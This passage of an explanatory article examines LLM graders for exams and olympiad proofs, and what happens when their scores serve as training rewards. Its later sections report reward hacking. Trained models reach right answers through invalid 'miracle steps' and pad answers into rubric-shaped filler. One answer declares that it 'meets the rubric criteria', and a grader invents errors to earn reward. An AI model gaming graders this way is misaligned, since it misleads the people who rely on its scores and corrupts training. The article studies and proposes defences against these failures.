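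With the full rubric, scores hardly depended on which version did the grading. Differences between graders accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between answers for 95.6%. More expensive models gave much the same scores.

Lin then had the six versions regrade the answers to twelve of the questions, first without the criteria, then without either the criteria or the official answer. In the table, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders.

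| What the grader received | Reliability | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6% of full marks |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4% of full marks |

Removing the criteria made the graders only slightly more generous. Removing the official answer too raised scores further and made the graders agree much less. The effect was worst on questions the graders could not work out themselves, where the gap between scores for good and bad answers shrank to about a third of its former size. The gap held up on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out. More reasoning effort also began to help, as one would expect if the graders now had to solve the problems first.

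Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect. The evidence is thin because each grader marked each answer only once. Three of the twelve questions were also essays with no published answer, so for those, removing the criteria alone left the graders with only the question. And because no human marked the answers, high reliability shows only that the graders agreed with one another.

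The result also seems to conflict with ProofBench, where the marking scheme reduced over-marking far more than the reference solution did. The kind of work probably explains the difference. Many of Lin's questions had short answers that a grader could compare with the official one, whereas many proofs have no such answer. The responses to Lin's questions also came from capable models and earned about 87% of the marks, so few can have combined a correct result with a badly broken argument. In the limit example, a grader can reject "the limit does not exist" using only the official answer, "5", but needs the criteria to know that cancelling is worth 2 points.

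### Comparing and quoting before scoring

Once a grader has a rubric, the prompt can still control how it applies each item. Chen and Wan tested this in 2024 with GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, on physics explanations with three yes-or-no items each. They compared three sets of instructions:

- **Reason.** Explain why the student's work does or doesn't satisfy the item, then mark it.
- **Compare.** Compare the work with the item and its notes, decide whether it satisfies the item, then mark it.
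- **Quote.** Copy out the relevant words from the rubric and from the student, state how similar they are, then mark the item.

The table shows the share of answers on which GPT-4o's three marks matched neither human grader. The short rubric was nearly the same as the one the humans used, and the detailed rubric added notes on acceptable wording.

| Rubric and instructions | Question 1 (96 answers) | Question 2 (83) | Question 3 (77) |
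|---|---|---|---|
| Short rubric, reason | 22.9% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
| Detailed rubric, reason | 15.6% | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Detailed rubric, compare | 14.6% | 21.7% | 29.9% |
| Detailed rubric, quote | 28.1% | 24.1% | 31.2% |
| Rubric revised after errors, compare | | 9.6% | 18.2% |

Comparing before scoring helped on all three questions, but only by one to three answers each, which is within the normal variation between runs. Quoting did worse than comparing on every question, and much worse on the first, where it led to 27 disagreements instead of 14.

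This is a reason to be cautious about requiring evidence, but not a clear reason to reject it. The instructions to quote also required GPT-4o to classify the student's words as similar to the rubric, very different from it, or irrelevant, and similarity is what misleads an over-optimistic grader. A fairer test would have the model quote the student and then judge whether the quoted words meet the condition. At the Indian Olympiad, GPT-5.5 had to locate the evidence but did not have to rate its resemblance to the rubric.

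The biggest improvement came from studying GPT-4o's mistakes and writing notes to prevent them. On Question 2, about a ball launched by a spring, GPT-4o had under-marked students who left out an energy term that was zero anyway or who described a height in words instead of symbols. After notes were added instructing it to accept both, the number of disagreements fell from 18 to 8.

On Question 3, about two colliding boulders, some notes had to make the grading stricter. One was an instruction to GPT-4o not to count merely saying "put them together" as using the Pythagorean theorem. Adding notes to the existing detailed rubric only reduced disagreement from 29.9% to 27.3%. Replacing the old notes with four short ones aimed at observed errors reduced it to 18.2%. The short rubric's 19.5% disagreement was a lucky result, since five more runs averaged 27%.

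Chen and Wan conclude that too much explanation can make the model favour some ways of expressing an idea over others that are just as good. Like the Indian team, they tested the revised rubrics on the answers that had prompted the revisions.

### Adding up points in a broken proof

A grader that judges each item separately can give points for steps that an earlier mistake has made worthless, and better wording alone may not fix this.

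In Problem 6 of the 2025 USAMO, cupcakes are arranged in a circle, and each of n people can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, with each group worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets a total worth at least 1 to them. The marking scheme gives points for defining a suitable graph (a network of links), for applying Hall's theorem, which gives the condition under which everyone can have a different partner, and for reducing the problem to a smaller one.

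One of the flawed proofs that Ospanov and colleagues collected links each person to single cupcakes instead of groups. The argument fails immediately because someone who needs several cupcakes to reach 1 may have no links. The experts gave this proof 0 out of 7.

Gemini 3 Pro had the marking scheme and a reference solution, and it identified the mistake. It took off points for the graph but gave full credit for Hall's theorem and for the reduction. Over 16 runs, it gave the proof an average of 5.25 points, and its most common score was 6.

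Other graders gave worthless proofs higher scores when they had the marking scheme. Kimi-K2.5 gave one such proof of the same problem an average of 0.69 points without the scheme and listed six major faults. With the scheme and reference solution, it gave the proof 7 points in all 16 runs and called the graph "a viable reformulation". GPT-5-mini's score for a proof that also deserved no points rose from 0.75 to 5.62. It pointed out that the use of Hall's theorem depended on a faulty graph, but still gave partial credit.

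These cases are not typical, because the researchers picked them for their large gaps. They attribute the gaps to the scheme, which has the grader answer a series of separate questions instead of judging the proof as a whole. A bad proof may satisfy many of these questions because it can name the right theorem and follow the right outline. The researchers describe this as a weakness of smaller models and write that larger ones carry an error through to later items. But Gemini's marks for the cupcake proof show that a strong model can also fail to do so.

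Denying all credit after the first mistake would be just as wrong. Suppose a student in the limit example factors the numerator incorrectly as (x − 3)(x + 1), cancels x − 3 and gets 4. The student loses the points for factoring, but the cancelling is sound and many examiners would give credit for it. The Indian Olympiad rubrics contain rules for errors carried forward like this one, and Pathak and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes applied these rules differently from the examiners.

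One possible remedy is to state in the rubric when the points for one step depend on another. For example, a rubric could give no points for Hall's theorem unless the graph links people to groups of cupcakes. It could also state that a slip in factoring does not affect the points for cancelling. Neither team tested such rules in isolation.

Running the grader repeatedly did not reduce its over-optimism. Gemini's signed error was +1.35 points for a single run and +1.38 for the most common score across 16 runs. All 16 runs gave the same score on 38 of the 48 test proofs. Ospanov and colleagues had set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to only 0.1, so the runs were unlikely to differ much.

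### Arguing for every possible score

The same researchers' remedy, MABGrader, has the model argue for each possible score, including those it would not have chosen by itself. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play. Here each score from 0 to 7 is a machine, and the payout is a rating of the argument for that score.

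1. The model writes eight separate arguments, one for each possible score, each making the best case that its score is correct.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, rates how fair an argument is on a scale from 1 to 5. The method converts this to a reward between 0 and 1, so that a 3 becomes 0.5.
3. After rating every argument once, the model makes eight more ratings. Each time, the method picks the score with the highest value of *average reward + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / N)*, where *t* is the number of the round and *N* is how many ratings that score has had.
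4. The score with the best-rated argument becomes the grade.

The square root is larger for scores based on few ratings, so an argument with few ratings gets another chance if its score is close to the lead. Suppose one argument always gets a 5 and all but one of the others get low ratings. If the exception first gets a 4, it is rated again once the leader has had four ratings. If it first gets a 3, it is never rated again, because 16 rounds are too few for it to catch up.

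On the cupcake proof, the argument for 0 was that applying Hall's theorem to the wrong graph proves nothing. The argument for 6 depended on the claim that the student had corrected the graph without saying so, which the proof does not support. MABGrader gave the proof 0, as the experts had.

A less convincing example is a proof of problem 5 with an indexing error, for which the experts took off two points. All 16 ordinary runs gave the proof full marks, and one treated the error as a typo. MABGrader gave the correct score of 5, but the model had rated the argument for 7 just as highly, and the method returned the lower of the tied scores. Like strict wording, this rule favours lower marks whether or not the model has identified the error. Elsewhere the paper describes breaking ties at random, and it does not report how often ties decided the grade.

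### The test proofs and the results

The researchers' test collection, Trojan-Bench, has two parts. One contains the 48 USAMO proofs into which people inserted errors by hand. The other contains 200 proofs of problems from four competitions, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in a loop. Given a target number of points for each rubric item, the model wrote a proof with errors to match, then criticised and revised it. One example in its prompt is an otherwise correct proof about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n that loses one of 7 points because it never shows that nᵏ has at most k digits. Experts checked 50 of the generated proofs, and their scores were within one point of the target for 83%.

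Further training on the generated proofs also improved the small model Qwen3.5-9B's grading. Its kappa with the experts on the hand-made proofs rose from 0.02 to 0.35, or to 0.23 when the training set excluded the USAMO 2025 problems. On ProofBench, where it had the reference solution and marking scheme, its kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and its signed error fell from +1.11 to +0.15 points.

The main results for MABGrader come from the 48 hand-made proofs. The table compares MABGrader with the most common score from 16 runs of the ProofGrader prompt.

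| Model | Kappa, 16 runs | Kappa, MABGrader | Signed error, 16 runs | Signed error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader improves kappa by 26.4%. That figure averages the relative gains for four models, which range from zero for DeepSeek to 39% for Qwen. The method helped the three models that over-marked but barely helped DeepSeek, which did not over-mark. None of the four agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other (0.76).

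Gemini gave lower scores overall and also became better at telling strong proofs from weak ones. Its correlation with the experts rose to 0.63, from 0.52 with a majority vote using a different prompt.

Most of the benefit seems to come from writing and rating the arguments rather than from the bandit formula. When Qwen rated each of its eight arguments five times, for a total of 40 ratings, its kappa was 0.56. With the formula, it reached 0.57 using 16 ratings. MABGrader still needs 24 model calls per proof, eight for the arguments and 16 for the ratings, compared with 16 for the majority vote.

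The researchers chose the 0.25 in the formula by trying five values on the same 48 proofs, although DeepSeek's kappa stayed between 0.61 and 0.66 for all five values. The method also depends on a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the model uses both to write and rate the arguments.

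## When the grade is used as a training reward

An LLM grader's score can also train another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, the grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over thousands of problems. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each score with the average for the same problem. The difference is the solution's advantage. Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which leaves their order unchanged.)

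The next table shows invented scores for four attempts at the limit problem. Attempt B is the constructed script, which deserves 6 out of 10.

| Attempt | Deserved score | Advantage | Lenient grader | Advantage | Over-optimistic grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +3 | 10 | +3 | 8 | +2 |
| B | 6 | +1 | 8 | +1 | 10 | +4 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| D | 2 | −3 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −4 |

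The lenient grader adds two points to every score, which has no effect on training. The over-optimistic grader makes only one mistake, but that mistake causes training to reinforce the attempt that never cancels more than any other.

Repeated rounds of training make this worse. Suppose one attempt in 100 contains such a shortcut, and each round multiplies its odds by 1.5. After 12 rounds, more than half of the attempts would contain it. In an exam, the same fault would continue to affect only one script in 100.

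### Right answers from invalid steps

Training on mathematics often rewards a model by checking only its final answer, without an LLM grader. By design, this check gives full credit to any argument that ends in the right expression. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied what a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns from this reward. Human annotators read 403 of its solutions with correct final answers, from four sets of mathematics problems, and found flawed reasoning in 152 (38%).

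The team sorted the flaws into six categories. The examples are the paper's own, and the counts come from its first round of annotation.

| Category | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for all n | 21 |
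| Miracle Steps | Writes x = 1003 after confused working that does not lead there | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws differ in seriousness. Many examiners would deduct at most one point for an unchecked division, but a Miracle Step leaves out the argument itself.

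One solution contains three of the six. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation for every n. The only answer is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

1. The model tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n. Both fail at n = 1.
2. It then tries f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, without any reason for choosing this pair. This is the Miracle Step.
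3. The equation holds at n = 1, so the model declares the pair a solution for every n.
4. To rule out other solutions, it considers only the case where g is always 1, and mistakes f(f(n)) for n². The error doesn't affect the answer.

A check of the final answer gives this solution full reward, even though the model has not proved that the pair works or that it is the only one.

The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers from its original training data. When they made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems whose solutions contained Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They describe this evidence as correlational.

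### Replacing the answer check with a rubric

The team then replaced the answer check with a rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which accept any valid method but require explicit links between steps. Gemini also scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the team trained a second small model to reproduce those scores. They used that model's score as the reward and changed nothing else.

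The table compares the two trained models. The first two rows cover AIME 2024, an American math competition, and give the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem succeeds. The figures in the first row are calculated from the published gaps.

| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
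| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |
| Flawed share of correct answers, by human annotation | 38% (152 of 403) | 33% (153 of 457) |

Gemini judged whether the reasoning was sound. It was stricter than the human annotators, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions they considered sound and accepting only 9 of the 304 they considered flawed. Harmless slips probably became more common because the solutions got longer, which left more room for them.

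The evidence for the 71% fall in Miracle Steps is weaker than it looks, because the counts leave out flawed solutions to which Gemini gave a full rubric score, the very cases where a rubric grader missed the flaws. In the human annotations, the number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, and the rubric-trained model was clearly better at mathematics. But the flawed share of correct answers fell by only four percentage points, which could be due to chance, so it is less clear that the model's correct answers had become more trustworthy.

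The small grader could also be exploited, because 17.6% of the correct-answer solutions it scored 10 out of 10 contained flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues kept this grader fixed while training the model and note that its scores may become less reliable as the model changes.

### Choosing a grader prompt for QED-Nano

A reward for proofs can't rely on a final answer, so the wording of the grading prompt matters more. Before training a four-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, compared five prompts for the grader that would supply the reward. With each prompt, GPT-OSS-20B graded 438 human-marked solutions to 22 competition problems, using a marking scheme out of 7.

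The team used a measure suited to training. For each problem, they subtracted the grader's average score from each of its scores, did the same with the human scores, and averaged the gaps between the two sets of results. In the invented table of four attempts, this measure gives the lenient grader an error of 0 and the over-optimistic grader an error of 1.5. Mean absolute error would reverse the ranking, giving the lenient grader 2 and the over-optimistic grader 1.

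| Prompt | Standard | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench, strict | The scheme is binding, and a missing step loses points automatically | 1.21 |
| GIMO | Report every issue, and separate fatal errors from gaps in justification | 1.36 |
| ProofBench | The scheme is advisory, and other valid methods earn equivalent points | 1.43 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the scheme, with little other guidance | 1.56 |
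| OPC | Follow the scheme exactly and be strict, because LLMs often bluff | 1.57 |

The team chose the strict ProofBench prompt because it had the lowest error. Its general call for strictness doesn't explain the result, since the OPC prompt also has one and did no better than the simple prompt. At KAUST, too, policies about points affected scores more than tone did. However, the ProofBench prompt tells the grader that it must follow the scheme and later calls the scheme advisory.

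Subtracting the averages removes any benefit from marking everything down equally, but a strict prompt can still have an advantage. If most solutions to a problem deserve zero, a grader that gives nearly everything zero will have a small error even though it misses the few good proofs. Most of the human-marked proofs on MathArena, the source of these solutions, scored zero. The paper gives no figure for a grader that scores every proof the same, so it is hard to tell how good 1.21 is.

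Speed also mattered, because each training step produced 1,024 proofs to grade. On another set of proofs, judged against Gemini 3 Pro's marks, the larger GPT-OSS-120B was barely more accurate than the small grader, with an error of 1.16 compared with 1.19. Adding a reference solution raised the small grader's error to 1.26, so the team left it out.

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, and some of them guard against graders' tendency to add up points in a proof despite a fatal error. One geometry scheme caps the total at 3 out of 7 if the proof assumes its central claim, even if everything after that is correct.

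In the two main stages of training, the model first imitated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a far larger model, and then learned from the grader's scores. The table gives average scores in percent. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in the first two rows, and scores in the third row are based on correct final answers.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
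| IMO-ProofBench | 20.4 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| ProofBench | 19.5 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 55.8 | 57.5 | 67.5 |

Imitation produced nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench, but reinforcement learning produced much of the gain on ProofBench and most of the gain on the final-answer test.

An experienced evaluator from the team then read a sample of the proofs, looking for signs that the model had learned to fool the grader. The evaluator found no clear evidence of this and agreed with Gemini's grades on most problems, though Gemini was occasionally a little more generous. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO 2025 problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. These results are encouraging, but they come from one person's reading of a small sample. The comparison was also with Gemini, a stronger model than GPT-OSS-20B,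 the grader used in training, and proofs that exploit the weaker grader might not fool the stronger one.

### Checking the grader's criticisms

A grader trained with rewards can also exploit them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. They noticed that it could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing the errors, so they trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. The grader's reward then became its accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis.

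The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the reward, so part of the rise could come from the grader learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly. Checking reported errors also protects mainly against false criticism, because a grader that misses a broken step and approves the proof reports no error to check.

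To find missed errors, the team had the grader analyse each new proof many times. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed errors reported in enough of the analyses, and full marks if it confirmed none. These labels replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. The finished model, trained on the grader's scores, could write proofs and check its own work, and human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

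Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave their meta-verifier an expert's analysis of each proof so it could also detect errors the grader had missed. They tested leading models on 888 proofs, most of which a grader had judged inconsistently. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the model's reasons also agreed with the expert's.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
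|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs, and even GPT-5.5 accepted over a quarter. A reward based only on the verdict would also have reinforced many rejections that GPT-5.5 made for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues therefore trained their own grader with the meta-verifier's rating as the reward, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 at judging whether proofs were valid.

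### Scores that rise while the work does not improve

Several experiments in 2026 trained a model on a grader's scores and measured the quality of the model's work separately. In an example close to ordinary marking, from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small LLM graded school-level word problems with the true answer in its prompt. The grader's scores rose sharply during training, while the trained model's accuracy on test problems peaked early.

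The gap between accepted and correct answers can become very large. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that an automatic verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 answers. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so the experiment shows how fast a known exploit spreads but doesn't show how a model discovers one.

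Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini and had three stronger models check the scores. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit on about 10% of medical rubric items and 20% of science items. During training, the researchers looked only at items for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Because these shares cover only newly credited items, they aren't directly comparable with the figures from before training.

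Using GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 53,447 cases of false credit. In 36%, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the grader credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. In the other 29%, the grader accepted a related idea or an answer that was only on the right topic. These proportions hardly changed during training, which suggests that the model being trained mostly exploited weaknesses the grader already had.

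Some answers included claims about their own quality. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows an answer to a physics question that describes a derivation without giving it and ends, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks, but gave only 0.648 to an answer that wrote out the formulas, which came from a differently trained model.

Keyword matching flagged such language in 75% of the first model's answers. The team had the same grader mark the flagged answers again after adding an instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness alone, and the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This regrading resembles the test suggested for the Brussels prompt, but it doesn't show whether the instruction would unfairly lower scores for honest work, because the team regraded only flagged answers. For its final comparison, the team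 required a grader to quote supporting text, then checked that the quotations appeared in the answer.

Another remedy is to make the rubric harder to predict. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on complete science rubrics. Late in training, its answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, an extreme version of the "rubric-shaped explanations" at Irvine. Almost all of the training grader's errors gave too much credit. When the team ignored a random half of the rubric items at each training step, the average score that a stronger model gave the late answers rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Scores still fell after their peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

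A grader that applies the rubric accurately can still reward worse work. In one medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues with the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and very little was for penalising errors.

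These last three studies used stronger models instead of human experts for the independent check. Those models may share some of the training grader's faults, in which case the actual amount of false credit would be higher than reported.

### Why exams are different

The 65% that Mahmoud and colleagues measured is not an estimate of false credit in a course, because students don't have thousands of scored attempts behind them when they write an exam, and the grader's mistakes on one script don't change how the rest of the class writes. Few students would also end a solution by stating that it satisfies the rubric.

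The comparison is closer when students can resubmit work to an automatic grader until the score rises, but each student still makes only a few attempts and can learn from the written feedback as well as the score. The ProofBench experiment also applies some of this pressure by selecting the proof with the highest grader score out of 16, but it does so only once, and the model that writes the proofs doesn't learn from the selection.

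A grader that works well for training may be a poor exam grader. QED-Nano's measure doesn't penalize a grader for giving every solution to a problem two points too many, because this uniform error doesn't affect training. In an exam, those two points could decide who passes. An instructor who wants to use the strict ProofBench prompt would still have to compare its scores with human marks on the course's own exam scripts, including correct solutions that use methods not listed in the marking scheme.
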